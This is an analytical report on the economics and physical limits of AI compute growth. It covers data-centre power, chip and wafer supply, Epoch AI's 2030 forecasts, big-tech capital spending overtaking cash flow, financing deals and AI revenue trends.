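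SpaceX is pursuing both grid power and gas turbines. On 29 November Elon Musk said that a new high-voltage connection would bring Colossus 2 almost a gigawatt more from the regional utility, the Tennessee Valley Authority. The utility has not confirmed that figure, and its last documented approval was for more than 100 megawatts, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026). At Colossus 3, a proposed site of up to 6 gigawatts in Arizona, gas turbines may supply power until the grid can. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026) reports that SpaceX expects $3.6 billion of grid upgrades.

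The grid upgrades cost little compared with the chips. Based on the GB300's price and power needs, each kilowatt of site power can run about $15,000 worth of chips. Enough chips to use 6 gigawatts would cost about $90 billion, 25 times as much as the grid upgrades.

Leaving chips idle for lack of electricity can cost more than building a power plant. If chips last five years, each year they sit unused wastes a fifth of their price, or $3,000 per kilowatt. A gas plant without carbon capture costs about $900 per kilowatt to build. Before counting fuel, an owner who has already bought the chips saves money by building a plant if it avoids a wait of four months or more.

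### Local opposition

Developers may find it harder to buy residents' consent than utilities' cooperation. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* cites a Gallup survey in which 71 percent of American adults opposed an AI data centre in their area. In a Pew survey last summer, 54 percent called data centres mostly bad for the environment, up from 39 percent in January. Arizona's attorney general has asked Cochise County to postpone its December vote on Colossus 3.

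So far, opposition has stopped few of the largest projects. The same map shows 8 contested, blocked or cancelled projects and 96 that are running or under construction, though its list of disputes is compiled by hand and may miss some. Local bans can also just move a project to another county. They would slow the whole industry only if they spread to most places with good power and network connections, or if states adopted them. Compute Forecast's *US Midterms 2026, Part 1* (2026) describes new political risks to approvals and investment after the Democrats' gains in November.

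### Epoch AI's forecasts for 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, which would lead to a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. It estimated how large a run each of four inputs would allow and concluded that the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP run would probably be feasible.

| Input | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) | What the range assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 1 to 5 gigawatts |
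| Power across many US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 2 to 45 gigawatts |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents for one run |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | Batches that grow with the model |

Epoch AI based its power estimate on Meta's Llama 3.1, which used 16,000 H100s and about 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times as large, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit numbers to double that gain, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the 2030 run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

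To see whether one company could get that much, Epoch AI projected that US data centres would grow from 40 gigawatts to 90 by 2030. Other uses would take 60, leaving 30 for AI. If the largest company had a third of that and used 80 percent of its share for one run, the run would get about 8 gigawatts.

Data was the most uncertain input. The public web holds about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, while a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use about 800 trillion under the Chinchilla rule. Developers could make up the difference by adding images and video, repeating text, or using text written by models. Reinforcement learning also needs far less human text per unit of computation.

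The 2025 successor, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, extrapolated past trends instead. It found that the power used by the largest training runs had grown 2.1-fold a year and projected that it would reach about 10 gigawatts by 2030. Its summary, *What will AI look like in 2030?*, describes training runs of about 10²⁹ FLOP on clusters costing more than $100 billion. Google DeepMind, which has an interest in the answer, commissioned the study.

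### How the forecasts compare with 2026

Epoch AI's 2024 forecast assumed that GPU production would grow 30 to 100 percent a year. Chip production has since grown at about the top of that range or faster. Packaging capacity more than doubled each year, on average, between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025.

A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take 20 million H100s about five months, at 8 bits and 40 percent utilisation. If one developer could use a fifth of the world's chips, the world would need 100 million H100-equivalents. By late 2025, manufacturers had delivered about 15 million, according to Epoch AI. The total would reach 100 million in early 2028 if it grew 2.5-fold a year, and in mid-2029 if it grew only 1.7-fold. So there would probably be enough chips by 2030, even with a long memory shortage.

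AI power capacity has grown faster than expected. The 2024 forecast was based on 3 gigawatts in North America at the end of 2023 and growth of 47 percent a year, which would give about 9 gigawatts now. The sites Epoch AI tracks already have 15.7 gigawatts, mostly in the United States, and the list is incomplete. Colossus 2 passed the low end of the range for a single campus four years early.

Number formats matter more than any of these supply figures. Based on NVIDIA's figures for Rubin, a six-month run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take about 4.5 gigawatts at 8 bits and 40 percent utilisation, less than the 6 gigawatts in the forecast. At 16 bits it would take about 20 gigawatts, more than twice what Epoch AI expected the largest company to have. NVIDIA's figures are probably somewhat optimistic, so the run would need more power in both cases.

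However, developers are using less computing power than the supply would allow. All the chips at Colossus 2 could do about 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP of 16-bit training in three months, almost five times Astra's total. Starting from Astra, the largest training run would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in late 2030 if the record kept growing 3.6-fold a year, but only in early 2032 at 2.7-fold. So the forecast could be right that a run of that size is feasible by 2030, even if no company has done one by then.

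### Will electricity or money decide?

In 2024, Epoch AI forecast that power would probably limit AI training before chip production did. But a year later, it concluded that power was unlikely to hold back training before 2028, and that developers could probably solve the problem after that by using off-grid gas plants, using solar panels and batteries, or splitting a training run among several sites.

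The pessimistic case is that power supply can't grow quickly enough, or by enough at a single site, to meet demand. The head of NextEra, a large US power company, said in 2024 that sites for 1-gigawatt data centres existed but that finding one for 5 gigawatts would be hard. He also warned that gas pipelines could hold up new plants. Two utilities fought Amazon's plan to buy 960 megawatts directly from a nuclear plant, arguing that the deal would let Amazon avoid its share of grid costs. Even *AI in 2030* accepts that training runs above a few gigawatts may prove logistically impossible by 2030.

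Optimists about the electricity supply point to its low cost relative to chips. Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that building and running gas plants to power H100s would add only about 20 percent to the cost of the chips. It expected this to rise to 40 percent by 2030, because a dollar would buy eight times as much computing power and each unit of computing power would need a quarter of the electricity, so each dollar of chips would use twice as much electricity. A company willing to spend $100 billion on chips could probably afford the extra 40 percent.

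Events since then support the optimists for sites of about a gigawatt. They are weaker evidence about sites of 5 or 10 gigawatts, where a builder needs pipelines, permits and perhaps transmission lines as well as generators. Developers can avoid much of this by dividing a training run among several sites. Power shortages are therefore more likely to delay particular sites and raise costs than to stop the largest training runs before 2030.

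Chip factories may set a firmer limit. In the next few years, AI designers can get more logic wafers by outbidding other buyers, but only until they are buying nearly all of them. If their use doubled every year while total supply grew 20 percent a year, their share would rise from 12 percent in 2025 to 56 percent in 2028 and 93 percent in 2029. If their use grew only 30 percent a year, their share would still be below 20 percent in 2030.

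Once AI chips use almost all advanced wafers, computing power can grow only as fast as new factories and better chips allow. Epoch AI estimated that TSMC could expand its wafer output about 27 percent a year if it increased its investment by 50 percent every year. Since the H100, speed per die has grown about 19 percent a year for 16-bit calculations and 45 percent for 8-bit calculations. At these rates, sales of computing power would grow 1.5- to 1.8-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold now, however much buyers were willing to pay.

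## How long can spending on AI computing keep growing?

Spending by the largest cloud companies has grown about 70 percent a year, and in 2026 it overtook the cash their businesses bring in. They can probably raise enough money to sustain that growth for another year or two. By 2028, however, spending would exceed that cash by about $1 trillion a year, and investors would have to cover the difference unless AI revenue grew much faster. If spending stopped rising, annual sales of computing power would still grow 30 to 49 percent a year, because each dollar would keep buying more of it.

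### Two forecasts that cost would end the trend

In 2018 OpenAI reported that the computation behind the largest AI experiments was doubling about every three and a half months. A month later, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, asked how long anyone could afford this. At that pace computation grows tenfold in just under a year, while its price was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. Carey calculated that the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. (Carey subtracted times where the sum needs growth rates. The correct range is 1.05 to 1.3 years, which brings the dates below forward by three to six months.)

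Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero, then the largest experiment, cost about $10 million. A technology company might spend $20 billion on one experiment, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google at the time. The trend would reach that level in 3.5 to 4.5 years, or during 2022. The US government might spend 1 percent of GDP, the share it had spent on the Manhattan Project, which would be $200 billion. The trend would reach that level in 5 to 6 years. Special hardware that made computation a thousand times cheaper would add three or four more years, so the trend had to end by about 2028.

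*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), repeated the estimate with cloud prices. Renting Google's TPUs cost about $450 for 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, if the chips always ran at full speed. At that price, training GPT-3 would have cost $1.65 million. A model that kept up with the trend would have been about 300 times as large by the end of 2021 and cost over $450 million. If the trend continued, the cost would soon exceed that of some famous projects.

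| Benchmark | Cost | When one training run would cost as much |
|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| Search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| One year of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's GDP | $450 billion | October 2024 |
| Everything the United States produces in a year | US GDP | June 2026 |

Lohn and Musser's figure for Apollo, 2.2 percent of GDP, is probably about four times too high, since by Carey's numbers NASA's whole budget was 0.55 percent at its peak. But the trend is so steep that a fourfold error moves the date it reaches that level by only seven months. Cheaper computation would also delay the limit only slightly. If the amount of computation a dollar buys doubled every four years, the cost would pass US GDP in November 2026, and if it doubled every two years, in May 2027. Lohn and Musser concluded that the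 trend would break within two to three years, if it hadn't already.

Epoch AI estimates that growth in the computing power used for the largest training runs slowed to about 4.2-fold a year after 2018, and CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* also describes slower growth at the start of the 2020s. Had the earlier trend continued, the largest training run would have matched GPT-6 Astra's by the end of 2022 and been more than 8,000 times its size by September 2026. Greg Brockman of OpenAI told a congressional committee in 2018 that the company expected the trend to last another five years, but growth slowed sooner.

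The forecasters were right that the trend would end, but it ended before anyone had come close to the budgets they thought would end it. If Astra's 100,000 GPUs were GB300s that cost $42,000 each and last five years, 109 days of training used up about $250 million worth of chips. That is about an eightieth of Carey's limit for a company. By contrast, total spending on AI computing, most of which goes to running models for users, to experiments and to other companies' work, has passed every benchmark in the table except GDP.

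### Spending has overtaken cash flow

Capital expenditure, or capex, is what a company spends on buildings and equipment. Operating cash flow is the cash its business brings in before that spending, and free cash flow is what remains afterwards.

In June 2026 Epoch AI fitted trends to the financial results of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle since the release of GPT-4. Their combined capital expenditure was growing about 70 percent a year and their operating cash flow about 23 percent. At those rates, capital expenditure would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Starting the cash-flow trend in a different quarter moved that date to between the second and fourth quarters.

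The forecast held up well. Advisor Perspectives (2026) dates the point when capex overtook operating cash flow to the second quarter. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that over the first nine months of the year, the five companies had $556.9 billion in capex and $542.9 billion in operating cash flow. Capex had never exceeded operating cash flow in figures going back to 2011, and a year earlier the companies had $143.5 billion left over.

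Epoch AI was less accurate about individual companies. It expected free cash flow to turn negative at Alphabet in early 2027 and at Meta that summer, but Alphabet's was already negative in the second quarter of 2026 and Meta's in the third. The figures below come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026) and, for Oracle, *Oracle Reports $288 Billion in Future Lease Commitments Amid Cash Flow Gap* (EconoTimes, 2026).

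| Company | Capex in the quarter ($ billion) | Free cash flow ($ billion) | Capex planned for 2026 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | −33.5 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | −9.1 | 195 to 205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | +18.6 | 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | −2.1 | 135 to 145 |
| Oracle (June to August) | 28.5 | −5.4 | |

(Amazon's and Microsoft's capex includes equipment on finance leases, which costs little cash at signing.)

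Alphabet's numbers look worse than its underlying business because it paid a $5.2 billion EU fine in the quarter and built up a stock of TPUs to sell. Oracle's look better because its customers paid $11.4 billion in advance. Without those payments, its gap would have been $16.8 billion.

Spending has not slowed so far. Capex at the first four companies was 84 percent higher than a year earlier. Wall Street's forecast for AI capex in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion by July, according to The Next Web (2026). Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027, while 王 cites an industry forecast of $1.3 trillion for that year.

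A simple projection of how quickly the gap could widen starts with capex and operating cash flow at $750 billion each in 2026, roughly where the five companies are. Each then keeps growing at Epoch AI's rate for it.

| Year | Capex ($ billion) | Operating cash flow ($ billion) | Gap ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 750 | 750 | 0 |
| 2027 | 1,275 | 920 | 350 |
| 2028 | 2,170 | 1,130 | 1,030 |
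| 2029 | 3,690 | 1,400 | 2,290 |

The projection probably overstates the gap, because data centres that open in 2027 and 2028 should earn money and make cash flow grow faster. S&P, a credit-rating agency, expects free cash flow at six large builders to stay negative in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029.

The size of the economy sets a broader limit on spending. In May, Epoch AI estimated that worldwide capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year, equal to nearly 1 percent of world output or 3 percent of US GDP. Carey had thought a government would spend at most 1 percent of US GDP, though that limit was for a single experiment. Three more years of 70 percent growth would take the total to almost $5 trillion a year, or about 13 percent of US GDP if the economy grew 5 percent a year before adjusting for inflation.

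### Where the rest of the money comes from

The cloud companies first freed up cash by paying their shareholders less. Ehsan reports that the five companies cut share buybacks by 83 percent, to $13.6 billion, and that buybacks and dividends together now take 9.3 percent of operating cash flow, down from 27.4 percent. Further cuts to these payouts would free up little more cash.

The hyperscalers are also raising money from outside investors. Alphabet raised $12.4 billion from share sales and $29 billion from debt in the third quarter, and The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* puts Alphabet's earlier equity raise at $85 billion. Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds at the end of October, its first dollar bonds since 2017, although cash from its operations still covered its capital spending. Meta holds more than $82 billion in cash and securities. It is also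 creating a new class of shares that it could sell without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control, according to *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026).

AI developers have much shorter records than these companies, but lenders have still backed at least one of them. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines the case of Anthropic, which announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its revenue was running below $9 billion a year. Investors have since committed nearly $50 billion of debt to it.

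About $34.5 billion of that pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. Investors lend to a company set up for this deal. The company buys the chips in about 16 stages as they arrive and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, the company can sell the chips, and Broadcom, which produces them for Google, covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. The largest part of this protected debt pays 5.75 percent interest. The other $4.5 billion is unprotected and repaid last, so it pays 8.5 percent.

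A further $15.2 billion pays for five data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of IT power. A company called Fluidstack will rent them and supply the space to Anthropic, and Google bears part of the loss if Fluidstack fails to pay.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. The $4.5 billion lent without protection is the best evidence for this, because those lenders rely on Anthropic and on the resale value of the chips, but it is less than a tenth of the financing. Broadcom and Google carry much of the risk on the rest, and both profit when Anthropic buys more TPUs. If AI revenue fell short of expectations, they would lose sales and have to honour their guarantees at the same time.

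The loans would also have to become much larger. Broadcom and two investment firms, Apollo and Blackstone, want to use the same arrangement for more than 20 gigawatts of chips by 2028. At the first deal's price per gigawatt, that would take roughly $700 billion.

### Is AI revenue growing fast enough?

Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading developers, has grown faster than their spending on computing. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that their combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI. Its annualized revenue was reportedly $65 billion at the end of July, or about $16 billion a quarter, so computing took around 60 percent of revenue. OpenAI planned to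 spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, more than its annualized revenue of $40 billion in August.

The comparison slightly favors Anthropic, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

The cloud companies' spending is harder to justify from AI sales alone. Alphabet puts about 65 percent of its technical spending into servers and network equipment, which it expects to last six years, and the rest into data centres, which last longer. If the four companies' $730 billion for 2026 is divided the same way, and data centres last 20 years on average, depreciation on that year's spending will be about $90 billion a year. Revenue from all generative AI is approaching $200 billion a year. Depreciation on two such years of investment would equal nearly all of that revenue, before the cost of electricity, staff and interest.

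This figure leaves out some of the money companies make from AI, such as what Meta earns from more effective advertising, and companies use some of the new equipment for ordinary cloud work. Still, revenue has to keep growing quickly for the investment to pay off.

There are good reasons to expect spending on AI computing to keep growing. Third-quarter revenue rose 39 percent at Amazon's cloud business, 48 percent at Microsoft's and 103 percent at Google's. Customers have ordered $2.5 trillion of services that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle have yet to deliver, according to 中财网's *北美云厂商Capex激增拖累现金流 但AI订单2.5万亿锁定长期增长* (2026). Part of that backlog probably comes from AI developers, who can pay only if their own sales keep rising. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them is growing three- to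 fourfold.

You and Bye describe two ways revenue growth could go. The jump in 2026 may have come from coding agents becoming useful, in which case growth will slow once most programmers have them, much as OpenAI's growth slowed after the launch of ChatGPT. Or each improvement in AI may open up new kinds of work, and revenue could keep tripling. At that rate it would match the present world economy in about six years, so either growth will slow before then or AI will have transformed the economy. Growth may already be slowing, since combined revenue almost doubled in the first three months of 2026 and then took about four months to double again.

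### The fall in AI shares

Investors became more sceptical in the autumn. Meta's shares fell 7 percent after its results in October, even though its revenue beat expectations. A week later Alphabet's shares fell more than 12 percent, their largest one-day drop since the company went public, and Amazon's fell almost 7 percent in after-hours trading. Investors welcomed the results of Microsoft, which still had cash left over. AI shares fell further in November.

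Weak cash flow is only one possible cause. Alphabet's profit and advertising sales also fell short of forecasts, and Ehsan quotes a JPMorgan specialist as saying that investors care "so much more about EPS [earnings per share] than FCF [free cash flow]". Profits have held up partly because accountants spread the cost of equipment over its life. Spending in 2026 will therefore reduce profits for years, and will reduce them more if faster chips make the equipment obsolete early.

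A lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money. After a 12.6 percent fall, a company has to issue 14 percent more shares to raise the same amount. For the largest companies this is not yet a serious obstacle. Alphabet was worth $3.5 trillion after the fall, so its $12.4 billion of share sales were worth less than 0.4 percent of the company. Oracle is more exposed, since it already spends more than it takes in and has committed to $288 billion of leases that have not yet begun.

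### What happens to computing power if spending levels off?

If investors refused to fund spending beyond what the cloud companies earn, the companies' capex could still grow about 23 percent a year, instead of 70. The companies might also stop raising capex altogether. In either case, multiplying the annual growth factors for spending and price-performance gives the growth factor for the computing power they buy each year.

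The table uses two annual rates of improvement in price-performance: 49 percent, which Epoch AI measured for 2023 to 2025, and 30 percent, which it gives as the historical rate for AI chips. The table assumes that chips keep the same share of capex.

| Growth in spending per year | Growth in price-performance per year | Computing power sold, growth per year | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
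| 70% | 49% | 2.5 times | 2.5 years |
| 23% | 49% | 1.8 times | 3.8 years |
| 23% | 30% | 1.6 times | 4.9 years |
| None | 49% | 1.49 times | 5.8 years |
| None | 30% | 1.3 times | 8.8 years |

If spending stayed flat, a tenfold rise in computing power would take two to four times as long as it does now. If spending halved and then stayed flat, sales of computing power would return to their old level after 1.7 years at the faster rate of improvement in computing power per dollar, or 2.6 years at the slower rate.

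The installed total would be affected less, because the chips already sold would keep working. The next table sets today's installed total at 1 and assumes, as before, that sales have grown 2.5-fold a year for a long time and that no chips are retired.

| Years from now | Growth continues at 2.5 times a year | Flat spending, price-performance up 49% a year | Flat spending, price-performance up 30% a year |
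|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 16 | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 98 | 12.6 | 8.1 |

The installed total would grow tenfold in about 4.4 years at the faster rate and 5.7 at the slower. Even if revenue fell far below what owners had hoped for in a slump, they would have little reason to switch off working chips, because a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion to build but only $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

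Lower spending doesn't necessarily mean less computing power if prices are falling. Weak demand would squeeze the high margins of memory makers, TSMC and NVIDIA. If chip prices fell 20 percent while budgets stayed the same, buyers would get 25 percent more computing power. A forecaster who expects lower prices could therefore cut a dollar spending estimate without expecting fewer chips.

### How soon a slowdown would show

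Companies can't stop spending quickly because they have already made large commitments. At the end of September, Alphabet had commitments to buy $924 billion of equipment, energy and other supplies in future years, more than four times its planned capital spending for 2026. It had another $152 billion in leases and other obligations that had not yet begun. Meta has agreed to lease two sites, in Texas and Louisiana, from 2028 and 2029. Investors in Anthropic's TPUs expect to pay about $24 billion by the summer of 2027, as the chips arrive.

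A freeze on chip orders would take effect sooner than a freeze on construction. Epoch AI assumes that about three months pass between the sale of a chip and its first use, and the cloud company CoreWeave has cut installation to weeks. Even the fastest builders take up to two years to finish a data centre, so most sites that will open in 2027 are already under construction. If companies cut their budgets at the start of 2027, chip sales could weaken within the year, but new data centres would keep opening into 2028. Their owners would have a strong reason to fill them with chips, because empty data centres earn no revenue.

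Spending can also understate demand when there are delays. In October, Microsoft lowered its 2026 capital spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering data-centre capacity.

### Effects on AI capabilities

Slower growth in training compute has already delayed one milestone. In 2018, Carey estimated that simulating a human brain for 18 years would take about 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that the largest experiments would pass this by the end of 2021. The first model estimated to have passed it is Astra, in September 2026, nearly five years later than Carey predicted. The milestone is a loose guide to ability, because estimates of the computation needed to simulate a brain differ by a factor of more than 100 billion, and AI systems became very capable well before they reached it.

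Epoch AI sees no reason to expect AI progress to stop if growth in developers' computing power slows around 2029. The stock of chips would keep growing, chips would keep improving, and developers could still train new models with the computing power they had.

If growth in training compute slowed to 1.49-fold a year, AI progress that now takes a year might take about 19 months, by a rough calculation. Training compute has grown about 3.6-fold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI assumes that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to a third each year. Together these multiply effective compute by about 10.8 a year. With the slower growth in training compute and the same improvement in algorithms, the factor would be about 4.5.

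But researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, so algorithmic progress would probably slow too. If it slowed in the same proportion as training compute, a year's progress would take 3.2 years. A developer could avoid part of the delay by taking a larger share of the world's chips or moving some of its own from serving customers to training.
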